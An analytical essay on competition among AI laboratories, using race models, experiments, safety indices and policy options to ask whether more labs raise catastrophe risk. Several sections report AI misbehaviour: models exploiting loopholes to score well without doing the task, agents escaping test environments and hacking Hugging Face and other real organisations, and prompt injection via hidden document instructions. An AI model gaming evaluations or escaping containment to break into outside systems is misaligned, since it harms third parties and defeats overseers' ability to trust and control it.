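Under ordinary free entry, firms stop entering when a newcomer would lose money. In this race, a firm also suffers a loss if it stays out, so it compares the two losses, and the prospect of a loss no longer limits the number of firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about two rivals racing to AGI. The cost of a catastrophe falls on both of them, so it cancels out when each decides whether to move first. It cancels out completely only if the danger is the same whoever moves first and neither rival could reduce it by holding back.

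Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, extra resources reduce the risk because each firm can invest more in safety as well as speed. Above it, they increase the risk.

A fixed pool reasonably describes an industry in which a newcomer hires researchers away from existing laboratories and rents chips those laboratories would otherwise use. It fits less well when a company builds its own data centres.

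### Business stealing in Gan's race

In Gan's model, each laboratory has its own computing, so a newcomer adds to the industry's resources instead of dividing them. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N laboratories chooses what share of its computing to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A laboratory that does more capability research finishes the period sooner but has less time to build up safety knowledge, which raises its total hazard under Gan's main assumptions.

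A catastrophe at any laboratory ends the business of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against that rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much the market rewards a head start.

The pace at which the laboratories settle depends on what one of them would gain by arriving a month sooner than its equally advanced rivals. Receiving its money a month earlier is worth a fraction r of its stake, where r is the monthly discount rate. Its chance of winning the prize also rises from 1/N by about κ(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of its expected stake, Π/N + B, this second gain is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + N·B) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

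On the other side is the additional danger. Let V be the cumulative hazard that the industry would add if every laboratory arrived a month sooner. Gan assumes that each contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so one laboratory's hurry adds only V/N. The laboratory stops speeding up when V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V = N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle because a laboratory accepts a month's delay only if V is at least that large. Under a common rule that moves all the laboratories together, the hurdle is only r. Racing raises it by (N − 1)r, because each laboratory counts only its own part of the hazard, and by a further κ(N − 1)π through business stealing. Some laboratory wins the prize at any pace, so a laboratory can raise its chance of winning only by lowering its rivals' chances.

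For three laboratories, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A one-month lead raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%. The hurdle is 8.25% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, and business stealing accounts for 7.5 percentage points of it.

| Laboratories | Hurdle, % a month | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
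|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from the faster race. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories, so a new laboratory adds danger only by making every laboratory hurry. The fifth laboratory adds no danger because four already spend everything on capability research except the 5% for safety.

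Gan takes the number of laboratories as given, but his figures also show how an additional one affects the others. Suppose B is $100 billion and the prize is $300 billion, the ratio he uses. After allowing for discounting and the chance of catastrophe, each of three laboratories expects about $48 billion, while each of four expects about $31 billion. A fourth laboratory would therefore enter if competing cost it less than $31 billion, and the other three would together lose about $49 billion. About $18 billion of that loss is ordinary business stealing, because they share the prize with one more contender. The other $31 billion comes from the race becoming more dangerous. Even if the fourth laboratory's research cost nothing, the four together would be worth less than the three were before it entered.

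### How much rests on the inputs

Gan took the 75% probability for three laboratories and the 18-month takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that three racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, and chose κ to match. The 53% and 81% are results of the model, but they depend on this κ, which is not an estimate from any market. Halving κ, which weakens the reward for being early, lowers the probability for three laboratories to 49%, a larger reduction than removing a laboratory produces.

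The industry behind the 81% figure is also implausible. Its laboratories spend 95% of their computing on capability research and 5% on safety, which leaves none for serving customers. They can do this in the model because sales during the takeoff period do not count towards their payoff. A company that funds its research from revenue, or has to show revenue to investors, could not stop serving customers for more than a year.

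If each laboratory instead carries its own fixed hazard, a newcomer adds danger but does not necessarily make the others speed up. In that version, the hurdle is highest with three laboratories. A fourth gives each laboratory one more rival to take the prize from, but the prize becomes a smaller part of what each has at stake, and the hurdle falls from 8.25% to about 8.0% a month. Each laboratory then does slightly less capability research. If all four kept spending half their computing on it, the probability of catastrophe would be 84%. Because they slow down a little, it is between 75% and 84%. In Gan's calculations, total danger still rises with each added laboratory from one to five, but he has not proved that it must.

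The role of business stealing also depends on how dangerous the technology is. With three laboratories and the 75% input, making the prize a lottery that ignores arrival dates cuts the probability to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. But if each laboratory first had to count all the hazard from its own research, the probability would fall to 33%, and the contest would account for only 39% of the reduction. The order matters because a laboratory that counts a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed, including the gain from the prize, three times the weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%.

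With a 25% input, the average falls to 44%, and the total gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. With an input below about 12%, the laboratories would spend more than half their computing on capability research even with no reward for arriving first. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so Gan expects the right input for his model to be higher. A reader who thinks the danger is small should still attribute less of the race to business stealing than the main results suggest.

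### When safety wins customers

In Gan's model, a laboratory takes business from its rivals by being early, and also by being careful if customers can tell safe products from unsafe ones. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. His example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such errors lose the agency money or damage its reputation, and the agency can reduce them by paying for more safety training.

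A company that makes fewer errors has lower costs, so it sells more and its rivals sell less. Each company counts its own gain and ignores its rivals' loss. Tsoy finds that competing companies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model's developer may invest too little, because the companies using the model keep part of the benefit of the developer's safety work.

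Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. It has only one developer, and a fixed number of customers compete with one another. The model suggests that another laboratory could improve safety where buyers notice and pay for reliability. The same reasoning fails for dangers to people who are not buyers, since a careful laboratory wins no customers by protecting them.

### Laboratories that fail together

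Gan's two assumptions about hazard resemble two kinds of failure. If laboratories use the same methods and would fail for the same reason, another laboratory adds little danger at a given pace. If they fail independently, each laboratory adds a separate risk. Suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the middle column of the table, a common flaw decides the outcome for all laboratories half the time, and their outcomes are independent the rest of the time.

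| Laboratories | Independent failures | Half the time, all fail or none does | Always all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 31% | 10% |

Even with independent failures, the seventh laboratory adds only about five points, because one of the other six may already have caused the catastrophe.

A laboratory that copies its rivals' methods therefore wastes more money than one with different ideas, but it adds less danger.

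A shared flaw can also do harm short of a catastrophe for everyone. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a bug could disrupt finance or healthcare everywhere at once if those sectors relied on a few AI systems. If all the suppliers shared the flaw, customers would have no sound alternative. Several laboratories with different methods would limit that damage.

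### Waiting for a rival to go first

Correlation also affects the timing of product launches. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms each decide whether to launch an AI technology in the first of two periods or wait for the second. The technology may be unsafe, and if it causes a catastrophe, the firm pays for only part of the harm. An early launch reveals whether the technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. A firm that waits can run private tests, which may be misleading. The firm that launches first gets a larger share of the market later.

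Choi and colleagues assume that an early launch loses money on average in the first period, so it can be profitable only through what the firms learn from it or the market share it brings. The paper compares the two rivals' choices with those that would maximise their combined profit.

If private tests are perfect, two laboratories learn nothing from launching early, and their combined profit is highest when both wait. Yet each may launch early to take market share or avoid losing it. A head start is most valuable when both technologies are safe, because otherwise there is no rival to take customers from. If each technology has a 50% chance of being safe, both are safe 25% of the time when the risks are independent and 50% of the time when they are the same. Similar methods therefore make a race to launch more likely, even though they reduce the number of separate ways to fail.

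Firms can also launch later than would maximize their combined profit. This can happen when tests are poor and the firms' technologies are alike, because one firm's launch then shows its rival whether the rival's product is safe. Suppose that launching early costs a firm $10 million on average and produces information worth $8 million to each of the two firms. Together they would gain $6 million from a launch, but neither will pay $10 million to gain $8 million, so neither launches early. In Choi and colleagues' model, combined profit can be highest when both firms launch early, even though only one or neither chooses to.

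For a given first-mover advantage, the outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. When the risk is low, firms launch earlier than would maximize their combined profit. At higher risk they wait too long, and when the risk is high enough, both wait, as they should. Choi and colleagues also find cases in which each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, but both launch because each fears missing out.

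They call the delay "insufficient entry", but entry in their model means an existing developer launching a product. The number of developers is always two, so the result does not mean that there are too few laboratories. The result also depends on the firms being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, because nobody can learn from a rival's failure if that failure is irreversible.

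A lone developer can also launch too early. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist chooses the right time to launch only when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of its customers' gains to its profit. Suppose a monopolist pays for $1 of every $5 of harm and its customers gain $2 for every $1 of its profit. It leaves out four times as much harm as it counts but only twice as much benefit, so it is too willing to launch early.

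### When two laboratories hold back

The laboratories in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep to it. Real companies can watch one another and respond, so a laboratory that slows down has some hope that its rival will too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, consider two firms that can change their speed at any moment, while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means advancing only as fast as safety does.

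A firm's profit grows at rate α while it races at top speed and shrinks at rate β while its rival does. Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, safety advances at half the top speed, and the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both only keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5%. When the hazard is below 5% a year, the firms find the extra five points of growth worth the risk. Firms that start level then cannot keep pacing indefinitely in the equilibria Fudenberg and Koh study, where each firm responds only to the current state of the race.

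A firm that is ahead can keep pace with safety while its rival races to catch up. It gives up ten percentage points of growth a year but avoids the hazard for a time. If the hazard exceeds 10% a year, this is worth doing even against a rival that never slows down, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is between 5% and 10%, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.

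More danger thus encourages restraint in this model because the hazard depends on how far the leader has gone, so a leader can reduce it by stopping. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, the shared cost cancels out. The firms in this model still ignore harm to everyone else. At a hazard of 4% a year, both race, and the chance of disaster reaches about 33% after ten years. Profit-seeking firms can therefore keep racing at a level of danger that would alarm the public.

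Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of a rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a new model. A firm can then build a lead before the other responds. With the same growth rates, a discount rate of 15% and a hazard of 7% a year, pacing can last if the delay is no longer than about 4.7 years. At a hazard of 5.5%, it can last only if the delay is no longer than about one year. Above 10%, pacing is possible with any delay.

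Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms, and adding a third could have two opposing effects. If its progress also reduced the others' profits, racing together would be less rewarding and the firms would have more reason to pace. But a firm that secretly pulled ahead would gain more, because it would take business from two rivals instead of one.

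## What has been observed about competition, new entrants and safety

In theory, a third competitor could make two existing laboratories more or less cautious. Observations can help to settle this if they separate three ways a newcomer might change the danger. It may put more pressure on the existing laboratories to hurry. It may be more or less careful than they are. And even if it is equally careful and nobody reacts to it, its experiments are another possible source of accidents.

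### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies to study competitive pressure. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units of experimental money against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the company in front won 100 units, or the two split them if they were level.

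A winner could still lose everything it had earned to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, each ends with 59 units. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 units, while the rival gets 8.6. The prize is no larger, so the player who chose Unsafe gains by taking the rival's half, and together the two expect about 10 units less.

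Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They had preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's willingness to take risks in an earlier gambling task did not predict their choices either. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, added later, behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Unsafe play was more common at the higher risks according to one caption, but less common according to the text.

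The clearest pattern came from an exploratory analysis done afterwards. In a simple version of the statistical model, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 45% chance to about 66%. The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with roughly 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely significant and disappeared when the model left out the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way.

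Every race had two players, so the experiment shows how people react to a rival's conduct but not how they react to the number of rivals. The number matters if people copy the worst conduct they see. If each rival independently has a 40% chance of choosing Unsafe in a round, a player with one rival sees Unsafe play in 40% of rounds, a player with two rivals in 64%, and a player with four in 87%. If people instead react to their rivals' average conduct, the number of rivals makes no difference.

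### Language models in larger races

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. People had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe.

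| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play rose when the race grew from three companies to four and fell when it grew to five, so the number of companies had no consistent effect. The design could not isolate such an effect, because the companies shared a fixed 4 units in each round and each company that chose Safe paid 1 unit. If everyone chose Safe, each company earned 0.33 units a round in a race of three and lost 0.20 in a race of five. Safe development therefore became harder to afford as the race grew, as it might in a market where each new entrant reduces everyone's profit margins.

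It is also doubtful that language models understand the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models. Describing a company's executive as a risk-taker rather than cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, far more than any difference between races of three and five.

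### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it develops or releases a model with dangerous abilities. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company writes that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promises to first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

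A single careless rival is enough to trigger this clause, so each additional laboratory makes a trigger more likely. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the least careful company limits the damage, but OpenAI could go from much stricter than that company to only slightly stricter and still keep the promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which plays the same role there, also changed in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A lead is harder to keep when there are more rivals. If laboratories' abilities were scattered at random over some range, the average gap between the best two would be a quarter of the range with three laboratories and a sixth with five.

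The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades nine companies, found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Some of the four companies gave rivals' behaviour as a condition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported the findings, suggested that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

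These policies show that managers regard rivals as a reason, or at least an acceptable excuse, for lowering safeguards. A company that wanted to loosen its rules to save money would probably also mention its competitors. The policies also changed when several laboratories already existed, so we cannot tell from them how much difference one more would make.

Laboratories have also accepted delays that their rivals did not share. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company acknowledged this hurt its competitive position. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and Anthropic separately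 delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, part of an earlier round of precautions, at about 20%.

OpenAI acted after its agents had caused security incidents, while Anthropic said its delay was unrelated to any such incident. Both cases count against the idea that competition makes caution impossible, but they don't show how much longer the companies would have waited with fewer rivals.

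Competition can also encourage spending on safety, as in Tsoy's model, where customers pay for fewer errors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but that AI companies neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes.

### How newcomers score on safety

Seven experts graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall score is an average on a scale where a C is 2 and an A is 4. In the table, "older company" means a technology business that existed long before it began developing language models.

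| Company | Founded | Overall score | Grade for its safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | Older company | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Older company | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | No |
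| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | No |

The three companies founded in 2023 have the lowest grades, averaging 0.48 against 1.67 for the other six. This suggests that the latest entrants are less careful than average, which would make further entry look dangerous. But the 2023 group is small, and age predicts grades poorly among the other six companies. Among the three leaders, the younger companies score higher, and Z.ai, which is older than Anthropic, scores a third as much.

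The companies are similarly divided on publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one, while the Future of Life Institute urges the other four companies to publish theirs in full. The panel gave xAI's framework a D, barely above the grades of two companies that had published none, because it did not link dangerous test results to decisions about release.

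Part of the gap may reflect companies' silence rather than carelessness. The panel worked mainly from public information, and the four companies that did not answer the survey are the four lowest-scoring ones, apart from Z.ai's near tie with Alibaba Cloud. But leaving out the area that grades openness does not help the newcomers. Anthropic would average about 2.4 on the other five areas and xAI about 0.3. Silence could still have lowered xAI's grades in those five, since the panel could not credit precautions it did not know about.

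A weak safety programme is less dangerous at a company whose models can do less, and DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the Institute chose companies for the index. However, a model that anyone can download is hard to recall if someone later finds a dangerous use for it. Two other recent entrants, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, are not in the index.

Tests of the models themselves rank the companies differently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One test measured how often a model exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's best models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Other Google models did best in a test of resistance to malicious instructions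 hidden in documents. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

An established company can do worse than a newcomer on one kind of safety and better than everyone on another. Neither the grades nor the tests measure the risk of a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims or assess practices such as protecting models from theft. A high score also does not mean the experts were reassured, since no company did better than a D+ on preparing for AI that might escape human control.

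### Accidents at established laboratories

The index's evidence stops shortly before the most serious accidents of 2026 became public. During a test in July, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the case as showing how advanced models can bypass safeguards while pursuing the goals they have been given. In another incident, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that misconfigured tests also allowed Anthropic's models to break into real organisations.

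The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google, among others, face wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. In many of these cases, courts have not yet decided what role the chatbots played.

The break-ins happened at the two laboratories with the highest grades, not at newcomers. This doesn't make the grades worthless, because OpenAI and Anthropic run some of the most capable agents and put them through demanding hacking tests, which gives them more chances for this kind of accident. They also reported what happened. A laboratory that has four accidents and reports three will look less safe, by number of reports, than one that has eight and reports two.

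The accidents show that a laboratory with a large safety programme can still harm outsiders, so a new laboratory is another possible source of accidents even if it is as careful as the best. Its effect on the expected number of accidents depends on whether it increases the total number of experiments. If accidents occur at a steady rate per test, the expected number stays the same when a newcomer takes over chips and staff from existing laboratories and runs the tests they would have run, but rises when it builds its own data centres and repeats tests that its rivals have already run.

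Both companies' agents escaped from test environments that were supposed to contain them. In the earlier example of laboratories that fail together, a common weakness limited the danger that another laboratory added. It does not limit the harm from smaller accidents in this way, because each break-in has its own victim and the damage adds up across laboratories. Common weaknesses do make lessons easier to share, since a company that reads about a rival's faulty test environment can check its own.

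### The case for a careful newcomer

Anthropic accepts that its products are dangerous, but argues in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This argument depends on the technology arriving at much the same time without Anthropic. It also depends on an unstated assumption that a careful laboratory makes the whole industry safer, rather than only raising the average laboratory's safety.

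Suppose three laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fourth enters with a 5% chance, also independent. The average laboratory is now safer, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe rises from 27.1% to 30.7%. The table shows what happens if the new laboratory changes how the other three behave.

| Risk at each of the three older laboratories | Total with the careful newcomer |
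|---|---|
| 12% (they cut corners to keep up) | 35.3% |
| 10% (no reaction) | 30.7% |
| 8.5% (they copy some of its precautions) | 27.2% |
| 7% (they copy more) | 23.6% |

Under these assumptions, a newcomer twice as careful as its rivals improves overall safety only if it leads them to reduce their own risk by about 15% or more. It could also help by taking customers from them, since they may then run fewer dangerous experiments. But research budgets at the leading laboratories have kept growing while they won customers from each other.

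There is some evidence that precautions spread. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. OpenAI has also written out the values it wants its models to hold, which CNA likened to Anthropic's constitution. There is also evidence against this. Anthropic, the company with the highest grade, is one of the four that weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and the Future of Life Institute's panel asked it to reverse that change.

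A laboratory with principles can also turn away dangerous business. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. But a refusal protects outsiders only if no other supplier agrees, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military work. A willing supplier is easier to find when there are more laboratories. If each laboratory independently had an 80% chance of refusing some dangerous request, all of them would refuse 51% of the time with three laboratories but only 26% with six.

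Rivals can also examine each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. Rivals know where such models tend to fail and have little reason to flatter a competitor, though they may have a reason to be too harsh. Tests of released models also don't show what happens inside a laboratory before release. Because this kind of exchange needs only two laboratories, it supports having a second more than it supports having a sixth. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that laboratories also work together on safety research, to counter a race to the bottom. That would spread precautions among the existing laboratories without adding another.

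Independent assessors can do some of the same work. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the agreements but concluded that they give less access than Altman had pledged.

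The remaining argument concerns power. According to People Matters, OpenAI says that competition helps prevent power from concentrating in a single organisation. A company with serious rivals cannot easily dictate terms to governments or customers, and the sum of gains and profits does not include this benefit. Each added laboratory contributes less of it. On the index of concentration used earlier, going from one equal laboratory to two cuts the figure from 10,000 to 5,000, while going from five to six cuts it from 2,000 to about 1,670. Six laboratories that all depend on the same few cloud companies may also be less independent than they appear. OpenAI itself benefits from a rule that lets many companies compete, though so would any newcomer.

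### What would have happened otherwise

Judging whether Anthropic has made AI safer requires guessing what would have happened if nobody had founded it. Had its founders stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or they might have lost arguments over safety and helped it advance faster. Many of Anthropic's customers would have bought from OpenAI, which would have had more money for both research and safety, and less reason to hurry. Google and Amazon might have put their billions into another start-up with less interest in safety. Each guess is plausible, and together they can support either conclusion.

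OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In its charter, it expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If OpenAI had not become a commercial company, Anthropic's founders might not have seen a need for a more careful rival. Later founders can use the same reasoning to justify another new lab, and former OpenAI staff have since co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

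Anthropic's pledge on evaluators came before OpenAI's, which suggests influence, but the order alone does not establish the cause. When OpenAI signed its agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the American government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Hugging Face break-in had also given OpenAI a reason to invite outsiders in. Rivalry, political pressure and this embarrassing accident came within a few months of one another, and each may have contributed.

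The index covers only nine companies, too few to separate these causes statistically. The dates of individual decisions allow a narrower test. If laboratories loosen safeguards soon after a new competitor releases a powerful model, and not in the months before, competitive pressure is the likelier explanation. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes because of a rival, which would make at least its own decisions public. But in August 2026 the company began rewriting the framework that contains the promise.

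## Limiting entry, merging, or agreeing on a pace

A laboratory can revise a commitment it made only to itself, so most proposals for restraining laboratories involve another party, such as a government, a merger partner or a group of rivals. Some proposals would reduce the number of laboratories, and others would change what each one does. Reducing duplicated research does not necessarily improve safety.

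### Charging for entry

In the seven-firm market, a licence fee of three times the $1 million set-up cost keeps the number of firms at three, which is best. With straight-line demand and constant marginal cost, the right fee is the set-up cost times the best number of firms, N. With N firms, each earns N + 1 times its set-up cost, so paying the set-up cost and the fee leaves it no profit.

A regulator would not have to set the fee exactly. Because the number of firms must be whole, three would enter at any fee above $1.56 million and up to $3 million. But the fee depends on the fixed cost, which for an AI laboratory varies widely with what one counts. Three times the cost of GPT-5's training run would be perhaps $3 billion, and three times OpenAI's research budget for 2025 would be about $58 billion.

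The regulator would also need to know what the excluded firms would have contributed. The fee raises welfare by $2.5 million if firms create no benefits beyond what they sell. But if each firm creates more than $0.625 million in benefits it isn't paid for, such as knowledge that others can use, closing four firms does more harm than good. Estimates of how much research one laboratory repeats range from 18% to 82%, so nobody can say whether closing laboratories would do more harm than good.

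A government could instead auction three licences and let bidders reveal what a place in the market is worth. It would then have to choose only the number of licences. However, the highest bidders might be the companies that expect to charge customers the most or spend the least on safety.

A fee reduces danger only by limiting the number of laboratories, and it takes money that the remaining ones could spend on precautions. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make a race between a few firms safer. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. Returning the fees as grants for safety research would be one way to support them.

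Safety rules can also act as an entry fee. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that mandatory audits are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Unlike a fee, which transfers money to the government, an audit uses up auditors' time. If each firm in the example had to spend $3 million on audits, three would still enter, but welfare would fall to $18 million, against $24.5 million under free entry. The audits would be worthwhile only if they prevented more than $6.5 million of harm. They might easily do so at a frontier laboratory, but are much less likely to at a company that adapts a small model for office work. Safety advocates reply that small models are risky too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

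### Mergers and a promise to assist

A merger saves a fixed cost but softens competition. If two of the three firms merge, and the $1 million is a recurring cost like a research budget, the merged firm saves $1 million but sells less than the two did separately, so its owners gain only $0.11 million. The firm that stayed out gains $3.11 million because prices rise, and buyers lose $3.78 million. Society as a whole loses $0.56 million. Merging seven firms into three would benefit society, but only if something kept new firms out, since the three would each earn $3 million and attract entrants.

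If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, they could avoid perhaps $9.5 billion of repeated research computing in 2026, on the middle estimate, but their customers would have one fewer supplier to bargain with. On Gan's assumptions, a company that doubled its research computing by merging could also progress about 41% faster at a given level of capability.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises something close to a merger. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a clause would end a race when it is most dangerous and free the losing lab's researchers to work on safety.

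OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough for the clause to apply, even though it now has investors who would lose if it decided yes. The clause also requires a clear leader, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In a race that close, each company can expect the other to give way.

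### A shared public project

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, lets many countries share accelerators that few of them could build alone. People who call for a "CERN for AI" want something similar, but they differ on what it should be. Some want a shared computing centre for academic researchers, which would add variety. Choi and colleagues favour public computing of this kind because it could make AI systems and their failures less alike. Others want a single international project to replace the commercial laboratories. This would save far more computing, since three laboratories doing identical work could pool their research and keep the same pace with a third of the computing.

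That larger project would also concentrate power, because whoever governed it would control a technology that no competitor could match. If its managers rejected a good idea, there would be no other laboratory to try it. CERN is an imperfect precedent, because its members are not competing to sell what they discover or to use it against one another.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if a government-sponsored project joined the race and put safety before speed, it could improve the overall outcome and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Switzerland is advancing a similar model, according to the Harris School's article.

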